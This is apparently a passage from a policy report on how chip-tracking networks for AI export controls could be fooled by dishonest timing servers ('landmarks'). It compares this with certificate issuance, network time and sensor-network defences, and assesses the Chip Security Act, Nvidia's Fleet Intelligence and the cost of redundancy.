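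The caps wouldn't stop Malaysia from slowing traffic to cause false alarms, or protect against a flaw in a program that all five landmarks run. A second program, written by a different team, would help only if the quorum had to include a vote from a landmark running each program. The measurement program is short, so writing it twice shouldn't take much work, but both versions might use the same published code for encrypted connections, and a flaw in that code could affect both.

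### Checking web certificates from several places

Certificate authorities already use observers in different places. Before issuing a certificate for a website, an authority checks that the applicant controls the site, often by asking them to put a random value on it. An attacker can pass this check by hijacking internet routes so that it reaches the attacker's server instead. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) says hijackers obtained false certificates this way in incidents at two cryptocurrency services, KLAYswap and Celer Bridge. The forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, voted without opposition to require checks from several places.

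*Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration* sets out the rule, which applies in stages. From March 2025 authorities had to make the extra checks but could ignore the results, which gave them six months to find problems before disagreement began to block certificates. Since June 2026 they have needed at least four remote locations, and from 15 December 2026 they will need five. The locations must be at least 500 km apart. One remote location may disagree if there are two to five, and two may disagree if there are six or more. The remote locations that agree must also span the regions of at least two internet address registries.

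Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, began checking from several places in 2020. At first, a single cloud company provided all its remote locations. By the time of the vote, such systems were handling millions of certificates a day, so the extra checks were practical. But they didn't stop the jabber.ru interceptors from obtaining certificates from Let's Encrypt, because the interceptors sat directly in front of the server, where a check from any location would have reached them.

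The rule also doesn't require different owners. *Clarification on multiple RIR requirement for MPIC* (Bonjean, 2026) started a debate among members about whether two registry regions meant two places or two sources of internet addresses. Aaron Gable of Let's Encrypt recalled that the drafters had wanted two continents and used registry regions to avoid having to define a continent. Henry Birge-Lee, who has researched route hijacking, said that locations rented from one cloud company protect against it if they are far enough apart. That is reasonable for route hijacking, but a landmark network that copied the rule could depend entirely on one company, so it would also need the caps on operators and hosts.

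### Khronos and internet time

Khronos is a program that protects a computer's clock against dishonest time servers. It runs in the background and takes over only when the computer's ordinary time differs too much from its own estimate. Rozen-Schiff, Dolev and colleagues (2024), in *A Secure Selection and Filtering Mechanism for the Network Time Protocol*, recommend the following procedure:

1. Collect a list of about 500 time servers from many regions.
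2. Pick 15 at random and ask each for the time.
3. Discard the five lowest answers and the five highest.
4. Check that the remaining five differ by no more than 50 ms and that their average is close to the computer's own clock. If so, use the average.
5. Otherwise draw 15 new servers. After three failed draws, ask all 500, discard the lowest and highest thirds, and average the rest.

The method works as long as fewer than two-thirds of the sampled answers are bad. If nine of the 15 are bad, six are honest. If an honest answer is among the middle five, the others must be within 50 ms of it to pass the check. If none is, the six honest answers can't all fit among the five lowest or the five highest, so some are on each side and every middle answer lies between two honest ones.

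Rozen-Schiff and colleagues calculate that an attacker who controls a seventh of the 500 servers would need more than 20 years, on average, to shift a clock by over 100 ms. The attackers they consider include a state with authority over the owners of servers on its territory. Their document is informational and not an official internet standard.

The 20-year figure depends on the share of servers under common control, which a list of addresses doesn't show. Beverly and Rye found that the ten largest accounts in the NTP Pool held nearly 1,300 servers. If most of those servers were active, the ten accounts together might control more than a seventh of the pool's active servers, which is about 890. Beverly and Rye also added two servers of their own to the pool's Hungarian section, declared the highest permitted capacity, and soon received 46.8% of that section's IPv6 referrals. A landmark network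 shouldn't let operators influence how often it uses their servers.

Landmarks' measurements can't be averaged like time servers' answers, because honest time servers should give nearly the same answer, while honest landmarks at different distances should report different round-trip times. An error of 100 ms is harmless to many clocks, but in a landmark's round-trip time it would change the distance estimate by 10,000 km. Distance also matters much less for time servers. Moura and colleagues found that the NTP Pool gave computers in Cameroon only one server and those in Nigeria two, although servers far away could have supplied accurate time. A back-end can't so easily use distant landmarks to make up for a shortage near Gdansk.

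The back-end could still copy how Khronos responds to disagreement, using a small random panel for routine checks and calling on every suitable landmark only when the panel's results conflict.

### Test chips that look like real ones

An operator can look for bad landmarks by having them measure chips whose locations it already knows. Liu, Ning and Du, in *Detecting Malicious Beacon Nodes for Secure Location Discovery in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2005), developed the idea for beacons in sensor networks. A malicious beacon would answer honestly if it recognised a test, so an honest beacon pretends to be an ordinary sensor, using a spare identity with its own keys, and asks the other beacon for a signal. The honest beacon knows its distance from the other's declared location, so a measurement that differs by more than the normal error reveals a false signal.

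If a bad beacon cheats on a share P of requests and receives m disguised tests, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − P)ᵐ

Eight tests have about a 57% chance of detecting a beacon that cheats a tenth of the time, and about a 94% chance of detecting one that cheats three-tenths of the time. The more sensors a beacon deceives, the greater its risk of detection.

A landmark network would need test chips both near its landmarks and far from them. Nearby chips, which should pass, reveal landmarks causing false alarms, and distant chips, which should fail, reveal landmarks reporting times that are too short. The test chips should sit in ordinary data centres, under ordinary company names, and connect as often as real customers' chips do.

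Test chips would work well against a landmark that is wrong for everyone because someone has moved it or slowed its clock. They would work much less well against a landmark whose operator has been bribed. Liu and colleagues assume that a bad beacon can't tell which requests are tests, but a smuggler can give the operator a list of chips to clear. If the landmark gives false results only for those chips, testing will never catch it, because no test chip is on the list. Even if it gave false results for one chip in a thousand at random, it would take about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of catching it.

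Hiding each chip's identity until the landmark has reported would make it harder for the landmark to lie only about chips on a smuggler's list. But the smuggler controls the chip's network connection and could mark its traffic, for example by connecting from an agreed address. Investigators might do better to hide a separate tracker in a shipment they suspect, so that they can test the landmark with a chip on the smuggler's own list.

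### When the watcher is deceived

The NTP Pool has faced similar problems. A monitor regularly checks each server and scores it up to 20, and the pool stops referring users to any server that falls below 10. Kwon, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Did the Shark Eat the Watchdog in the NTP Pool?*, describe how a dishonest server could recognise the monitor's internet address and give it the correct time while giving everyone else a false one. The address isn't hard to learn. Beverly and Rye explain that volunteers can register a server for monitoring only, so nearly all its visitors are monitors. About 17% of the servers they found were in this mode, though most of the owners probably had innocent reasons.

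An attacker can also use the monitor to remove honest servers. Kwon and colleagues delayed replies from their own test server so that it appeared to be about a quarter of a second wrong. The pool stopped referring users to the server after 3 hours and 35 minutes. It didn't warn the owner, because it sent emails only when a server's score fell below −15. If an attacker did this to the honest servers in a region, the pool would refer more users to the attacker's servers. The same attack near a restricted border could leave a back-end with mostly bad landmarks.

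Adding monitors helps only if the operator can trust them. When the pool tried a system with 13 monitors, some of them run by volunteers, Kwon and colleagues registered their own. A bad report could lower a server's score by five points, while a good one raised it by at most one. Two of their monitors falsely reported that a test server wasn't responding, which lowered its score to about 8.4, but honest reports restored it within minutes. The researchers estimate that two monitors reporting more often, or four on the same schedule as theirs, could have kept the server out of the pool.

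Kwon and colleagues recommend hiding the monitors' addresses, checking at irregular times, and discarding the lowest and highest fifths of the reports. If the remaining reports still conflict, the pool should use only monitors it runs itself. Most of this would suit landmarks, but the suggested way of hiding monitors, an anonymity network such as Tor, would add far too much delay to a test of distance. Test chips would instead have to rely on ordinary-looking addresses, changed from time to time.

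### Comparing errors and keeping records

Real chips can also provide evidence about landmarks, because chips in the same data centre should have similar times to any landmark. Suppose most chips registered at one site in Kuala Lumpur take 1 ms to reach the local landmark and 4 ms to reach Singapore. If one owner's chips there also take 1 ms locally but 30 ms to Singapore, either that owner's traffic takes an unusual route or the local landmark is reporting false times. This comparison can expose a landmark that falsifies times only for listed chips, which test chips would not detect.

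The back-end should also compare each landmark's new measurements with its earlier ones. Kwon and colleagues propose a similar check for time servers, in which the monitor learns the normal round-trip time to each server and distrusts measurements more than 10% longer. For landmarks, unusually short times are a more urgent warning than long ones. A very slow change is harder to notice if the back-end keeps updating the baseline, so it should also compare new measurements with those from the landmark's last inspection.

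Landmarks could also rate one another. In *Distributed Reputation-based Secure Localization in Sensor Networks*, Srinivasan, Wu and Teitelbaum have beacons monitor their neighbours' signals and share ratings of them. A new beacon starts with no reputation, so a beacon with a bad one gains nothing by rejoining under a new name. Each beacon ignores ratings too far from its own, and sensors trust a beacon only if enough of its neighbours do. The scheme can fail if bad beacons outnumber honest ones in a neighbourhood, because they can then rate each other highly and the honest ones poorly. It would also be hard to copy on the internet, where one landmark can't observe another's exchange with a chip. A good reputation, even one earned over years, is also weak evidence that a landmark's operator won't accept a one-time bribe.

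Signed, append-only logs make the records harder to alter. Each new entry includes a short digest of the one before it, so changing an old entry would change every later digest. Outsiders who keep copies of the latest digest can detect such a change. They should also compare their copies, in case the operator shows different logs to different people.

A log can expose a stolen key if the back-end accepts only reports that appear in the landmark's log, though it can't show whether a reported time is true. The thief would have to add an entry, and the landmark's operator could see that its server hadn't made it. Web browsers use public certificate logs for a similar purpose. The false certificates for jabber.ru appeared in those logs months before anyone noticed them, so somebody has to be responsible for reading the entries. Companies wouldn't want to publish where all their chips are, so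 the public log could contain digests instead of full reports.

### After a bad landmark is found

The back-end should stop counting a landmark's votes as soon as there is good evidence against it, but permanent removal needs more care. Liu and colleagues let beacons report one another to a central station, which removes any beacon with too many reports against it. To limit false reports, the station accepts only a limited number from each beacon. In a simulation with 100 beacons, removing most of the bad ones also removed about 5% of the honest ones when five were bad, and about 20% when ten were. With one of their suggested settings, colluding liars could get roughly one honest beacon removed for each liar. A panel of five landmarks is too small to lose honest members at that rate, so removal should depend on the operator's own tests and an inspection.

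Revoking the landmark's key is enough if only the back-end relies on its reports. Chips that check their own location must also learn of the revocation, and their owners might block the message. Beverly and Rye saw a harmless version of this problem when they withdrew a server from the NTP Pool. It had been receiving about 350 million IPv4 requests a day, and during the following month it still received about 25 million. Certificates that expire after a day or so would solve most of this problem, because a chip would reject the landmark unless the operator kept renewing its certificate.

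The back-end then has to reconsider every chip the landmark helped clear since the landmark's last reliable inspection. If the logs are complete, it can recalculate each result without that landmark's vote. Chips that no longer meet the quorum need a new check soon, from different landmarks. That check shows only where a chip is now, so a smuggler who had time to bring it back might escape detection. Chips that still meet the quorum are less urgent, unless their other votes came from landmarks that share the bad one's operator, host or software, because those landmarks now need checking too. The back-end should also rebuild any calibration curves that used the bad landmark's measurements. Inspecting landmarks frequently would leave fewer old results in doubt.

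Most disagreements will have innocent causes. If 50 landmarks are each tested once a day and honest ones fail one test in a thousand, there will be about 18 false accusations a year, probably far more than the number of bad landmarks. For suspicious readings from chips, IAPS recommends tracing the network route, checking databases of network addresses, and asking internet providers how their networks are arranged before opening a formal investigation. The same checks can be used for a suspect landmark. If they don't explain the disagreement, an inspector can visit both the landmark and the chip, since either could be at fault.

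## What do current plans for tracking AI chips provide against bad landmarks?

Published plans for tracking AI chips rarely include caps on each operator's votes, disguised test chips or public logs, all of which already protect other systems. As of early December 2026, no US law or regulation appears to set a standard for landmarks. Nvidia, which has the largest known system in use, hasn't disclosed how many landmarks it has or where they are.

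### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The act would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps detect diversion to restricted countries. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

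The Chip Security Act isn't law yet. Its supporters want to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). In November, the Act was one of three chip bills that senators were considering for their version (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, for the first time backed a group of bills on chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

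The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the location verification requirement, compared with 180 days in the original bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the March text and points out that timing checks are only one option, and that periodic audits at the buyer's site would also count. It is a blog post, and its writer disclaims any legal experience. Newsroom America lists company attestations as another option.

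Rehman thinks the Commerce Department would choose the method, but Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says each company would choose, and the department could require a second mechanism. The passages that Rehman quotes don't mention who may run landmarks, how many must agree or who should inspect them. Unless the department adds rules on these points, a company could probably comply with a network that one bribed operator could defeat, or with no landmarks at all.

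The Act would do more to limit the harm from false alarms. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, which is campaigning for the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The quoted words mean only that the Act doesn't require such mechanisms, though the group calls this a prohibition. A false alarm would then lead to a report and perhaps a visit, unless the chip's maker had chosen to add region locking.

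The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have published a rule or pilot of its own that requires location checks. Its new remote access rules address a different problem, the use of chips through cloud services. CSET recommended in September that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let companies try different methods before it decides whether to mandate any. Such a trial would be a good opportunity to test networks that include landmarks set up to report false data.

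### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The software lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The requirement as announced also leaves out other foreign buyers, including the distributors and shell companies that smugglers usually use.

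The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on the servers that hold the chips. According to NVIDIA (2026), the agent monitors power use, temperature and network traffic, among other things. It sends its data to a service Nvidia hosts. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the system estimates location from this data and from communication delays. Avellar and Grunewald wrote in September that Nvidia would run the timing servers itself.

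Nvidia doesn't seem to have published how many of these servers there are, where they are, how many must agree, or who outside the company can check them. Some secrecy about exact addresses is reasonable, but publishing how many bad servers the system can tolerate wouldn't help an attacker much. Customers accused of smuggling would have good reason to ask for that number.

### Four designs compared

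Besides Nvidia's system and the two IAPS documents, current plans include *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a proposal from the American Security Fund (ASF), an advocacy group, and GeoComply, a company that sells location checks. It urges Congress to pass the bill of the same name. GeoComply could profit if the bill passed, so its technical claims need independent support.

| | Brass and Aarne | IAPS implementation outline | ASF and GeoComply | Nvidia |
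|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Left open; chip makers or a government agency are candidates | Left open; servers may come from cloud companies | "Trusted entities", not named | Nvidia |
| Number of landmarks | Several dozen at most | Not specified | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Placement | Worldwide, with more in East Asia, South-East Asia and Eastern Europe | Main export destinations, with more near restricted borders | "Friendly jurisdictions", not named | Undisclosed |
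| Tolerance of bad landmarks | No figure | "A fraction" | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Independent checking | None specified | Enclaves prove which program runs | Servers time one another; no outside check described | Undisclosed for the servers |

Brass and Aarne estimate that coverage would take "several dozen" landmarks, with little allowance for failure. They define a deployment map as the scheme with the fewest landmarks that still gives useful results, and they suggest that in East Asia one landmark could cover a whole city or subregion. Where only one landmark covers an area, one false report can clear any chip there.

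The implementation outline recommends spreading landmarks across several providers and regions, mainly to withstand attacks that flood servers with traffic, and this would also make bribery harder. However, the chip first connects to one landmark, which passes the chip's address to others near the place where the chip claims to be. A dishonest first landmark could pass the address only to landmarks colluding with it. It would be safer for the back-end to choose the other landmarks at random, using the chip's registered location.

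The outline also relies only on the landmarks' clocks, so the chip provides no second measurement to contradict a dishonest landmark.

GeoComply and ASF make two claims that hold only under narrower conditions than they state. They call it physically impossible to make a chip appear closer to a server than it is, and give the example of a server in Singapore timing a chip in Malaysia. This is true only if the server reports its timings honestly. They also say that having servers time one another will prevent anyone from compromising a single point in the network. Those checks could expose a server in the wrong city, but a server in the right building whose operator has been bribed could pass them all and report false timings only for a smuggler's chips.

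### How large is "a fraction"?

The IAPS implementation outline states that its system stays accurate even when a fraction of the landmarks are compromised, and cites BFT-PoLoc, the design by Sheng and colleagues. The outline draws on interviews with seven academics but says its contents should not be taken as their views, so the interviews add little support for this claim.

Sheng and colleagues conclude that BFT-PoLoc withstands 2% bad landmarks, which is less than one landmark in a network of 36. Apparently, no landmark gave false information in the location test behind that figure.

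BFT-PoLoc's soundness theorem gives better support, but only for the claim that false locations won't pass. A system set to tolerate more bad landmarks also fails more honest chips, so accuracy doesn't stay the same.

The theorem also requires that no honest landmark underestimates its distance to the chip. The outline's calibration curve, which leaves about 5% of measurements above it, doesn't meet this condition. Suppose one of eight landmarks is bad, and each of the other seven independently has a 5% chance of underestimating. The chance that at least one of them does so is

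1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30%

Each such underestimate uses up part of the allowance for bad landmarks. A system designed to tolerate one bad landmark could therefore lose its guarantee in nearly a third of checks when one landmark is bad. A more cautious curve would restore the guarantee but cause more honest chips to fail the check.

### When one company runs every landmark

Using a single operator reduces the number of people who could corrupt a landmark, which helps if any one landmark can clear a chip. Suppose, for illustration, that each operator has a 5% chance of going bad. The risk of false clearance is then 5% with one operator, but rises to about 14% with three independent operators, because only one of them has to be bad.

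A quorum reverses this result. If two of the three operators must agree, the risk falls to

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

A company that runs every landmark can't get this benefit by adding servers, because a corrupt manager or a flaw in its central systems could affect them all.

Nvidia would be an especially powerful single operator because it also makes the chips and provides the service that receives their data. An intruder with enough access to its systems might be able to falsify both the landmarks' reports and the decision based on them. If another organisation ran either the landmarks or the service, the intruder would have to break into both organisations.

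Nvidia would have a conflict of interest because it earns money from selling the chips it would be checking. If it found that a large customer had diverted chips, it could lose sales and be investigated itself. Concealing diversion could hurt it much more if the government found out, so outright falsification seems unlikely. The conflict is more likely to affect judgements, such as how slow a reply has to be before a chip fails the check, or when a suspicious pattern is worth reporting. According to Transformer, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, when prosecutors and journalists were already describing cases.

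Nvidia doesn't appear to have answered the objection about bad landmarks, but it has offered some general reassurances. Converge Digest reports that Nvidia published the agent's code, which lets customers audit what the agent sends. It doesn't let outsiders inspect the servers that time the replies or the service that evaluates them. Nvidia also says it will keep visiting customers' sites after shipment. These visits provide evidence that doesn't depend on timing, although Nvidia carries them out itself. The company is also creating a chief compliance officer who will report to both the chief executive and the board, and who may be able to resist pressure from the sales staff.

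CSET's proposal for a third party certified by BIS would resolve most of the conflict of interest, but there would still be a single point of failure if that third party ran every landmark. The choice of third party also matters, because a company like GeoComply would have an interest in keeping the contract and in reporting that its system worked.

A cheaper compromise would let Nvidia keep its network while BIS or a university ran a smaller one. The second network would time a random sample of the same chips, and Nvidia would have to explain any disagreement between the two networks' results. For this to work, Nvidia would have to let its chips answer landmarks it doesn't control.

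### What redundancy would cost

On top of the $1,500 to $3,000 for setting up each landmark, Brass and Aarne tentatively allow $2,000 to $6,500 a year for data-centre fees and maintenance. If "several dozen" means 36, the first year would cost between

36 × ($1,500 + $2,000) = $126,000

and

36 × ($3,000 + $6,500) = $342,000

These 36 landmarks might each cover a different place. Tolerating one bad landmark at every place takes three landmarks per place, or 108 in total, and tolerating two takes five per place, or 180 in total.

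| Landmarks | Bad landmarks tolerated at each place | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0 | $126,000 to $342,000 | $72,000 to $234,000 |
| 108 | 1 | $378,000 to $1.03 million | $216,000 to $702,000 |
| 180 | 2 | $630,000 to $1.71 million | $360,000 to $1.17 million |

Brass and Aarne expect the whole system to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Over three years, 36 landmarks would cost $270,000 to $810,000, which would fit within that budget. Using 108 landmarks would cost $810,000 to $2.43 million over the same period, which probably would not fit.

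The table also assumes that three landmarks cost only three times as much as one. That is true if they sit in the same rack, but then one technician could tamper with all of them. Using separate operators and hosting companies would cost more, because each would need its own contracts and staff.

The estimates omit the salaries of people who monitor the network and investigate disagreements. Ten employees at an assumed $200,000 each would cost $2 million a year, more than all 180 servers. Inspecting 108 landmarks once a year, at an assumed $2,000 a visit, would add $216,000. Hardware security modules, outside reviews of the program and a second version of it would cost extra. Test chips would also add to the total, and each probably costs more than a landmark.

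A later IAPS estimate, which Transformer cites, is much higher, at 100 to 500 servers for about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Renting existing servers might save money, and a demonstration with Nvidia H100 chips used Google's cloud service. But if most landmarks came from Google, the network would depend on one hosting company.

Even $12.5 million is small compared with the $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips that reportedly reached China in three months, so cost seems a weak reason to leave out redundancy. Finding enough independent operators and sites near restricted borders will probably be harder than paying for them.

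### Is an imperfect check worth having?

Brass and Aarne concede that skilled and determined adversaries could probably get around location checks, but argue that "something is better than nothing". They compare the checks to an email spam filter, which is useful even though it misses the cleverest messages. Some smugglers will make mistakes, and the rest will have to spend money on deception and keep it working every day.

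BIS also has few investigators and needs help deciding where to send them, which AI Frontiers gives as an argument for the bill. Tavenner's interview with Feldgoise describes a simulation of more than 10 million scenarios. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks in any of them. Timing checks can also be repeated often. ASF and GeoComply cite a report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek obtained chips from foreign data centres whose equipment was dismantled and shipped to China after the sites had passed inspection. A daily timing check could reveal that the chips had gone, or at least had stopped responding.

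The chip industry's main trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, replied in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Industry groups had warned in an earlier letter that the requirements might cost too much without achieving their goals. The claim of infeasibility has become harder to defend. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", though Newsroom America notes that they never put it in writing. The "untested" criticism still holds for bad landmarks, because nobody has published a test of a chip-tracking network in which some landmarks gave false information.

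Bad landmarks also weaken the comparison with a spam filter. A reader can still judge a message that gets past the filter, but a false clearance may lead investigators not to look at all.

Suppose inspectors can visit 20 of 200 data centres a year, and ten of the 200 have sent chips to China. Random visits would find one of the ten on average. If a timing check flags eight of the ten, along with 12 honest sites, inspectors who visit all 20 flagged sites will find eight cases of smuggling. If bad landmarks make the check miss half of those eight, the inspectors will still find about four.

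But if bad landmarks clear all ten, the inspectors will spend 12 visits on honest sites. The other eight visits, chosen at random among the sites that passed, will find only 0.4 cases on average, fewer than they would find with no timing check. All ten could pass if the smugglers all shipped through one country and corrupted the landmarks there.

On these numbers, an imperfect system is still much better than none, as long as investigators don't treat a pass as proof. They could reserve a few visits for sites that passed, which would limit the losses if the landmarks were bad and might be how anyone first discovered the problem. Those visits should be unannounced. Rehman objects that the bill asks only for "periodic" audits, which would give an owner time to move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive.
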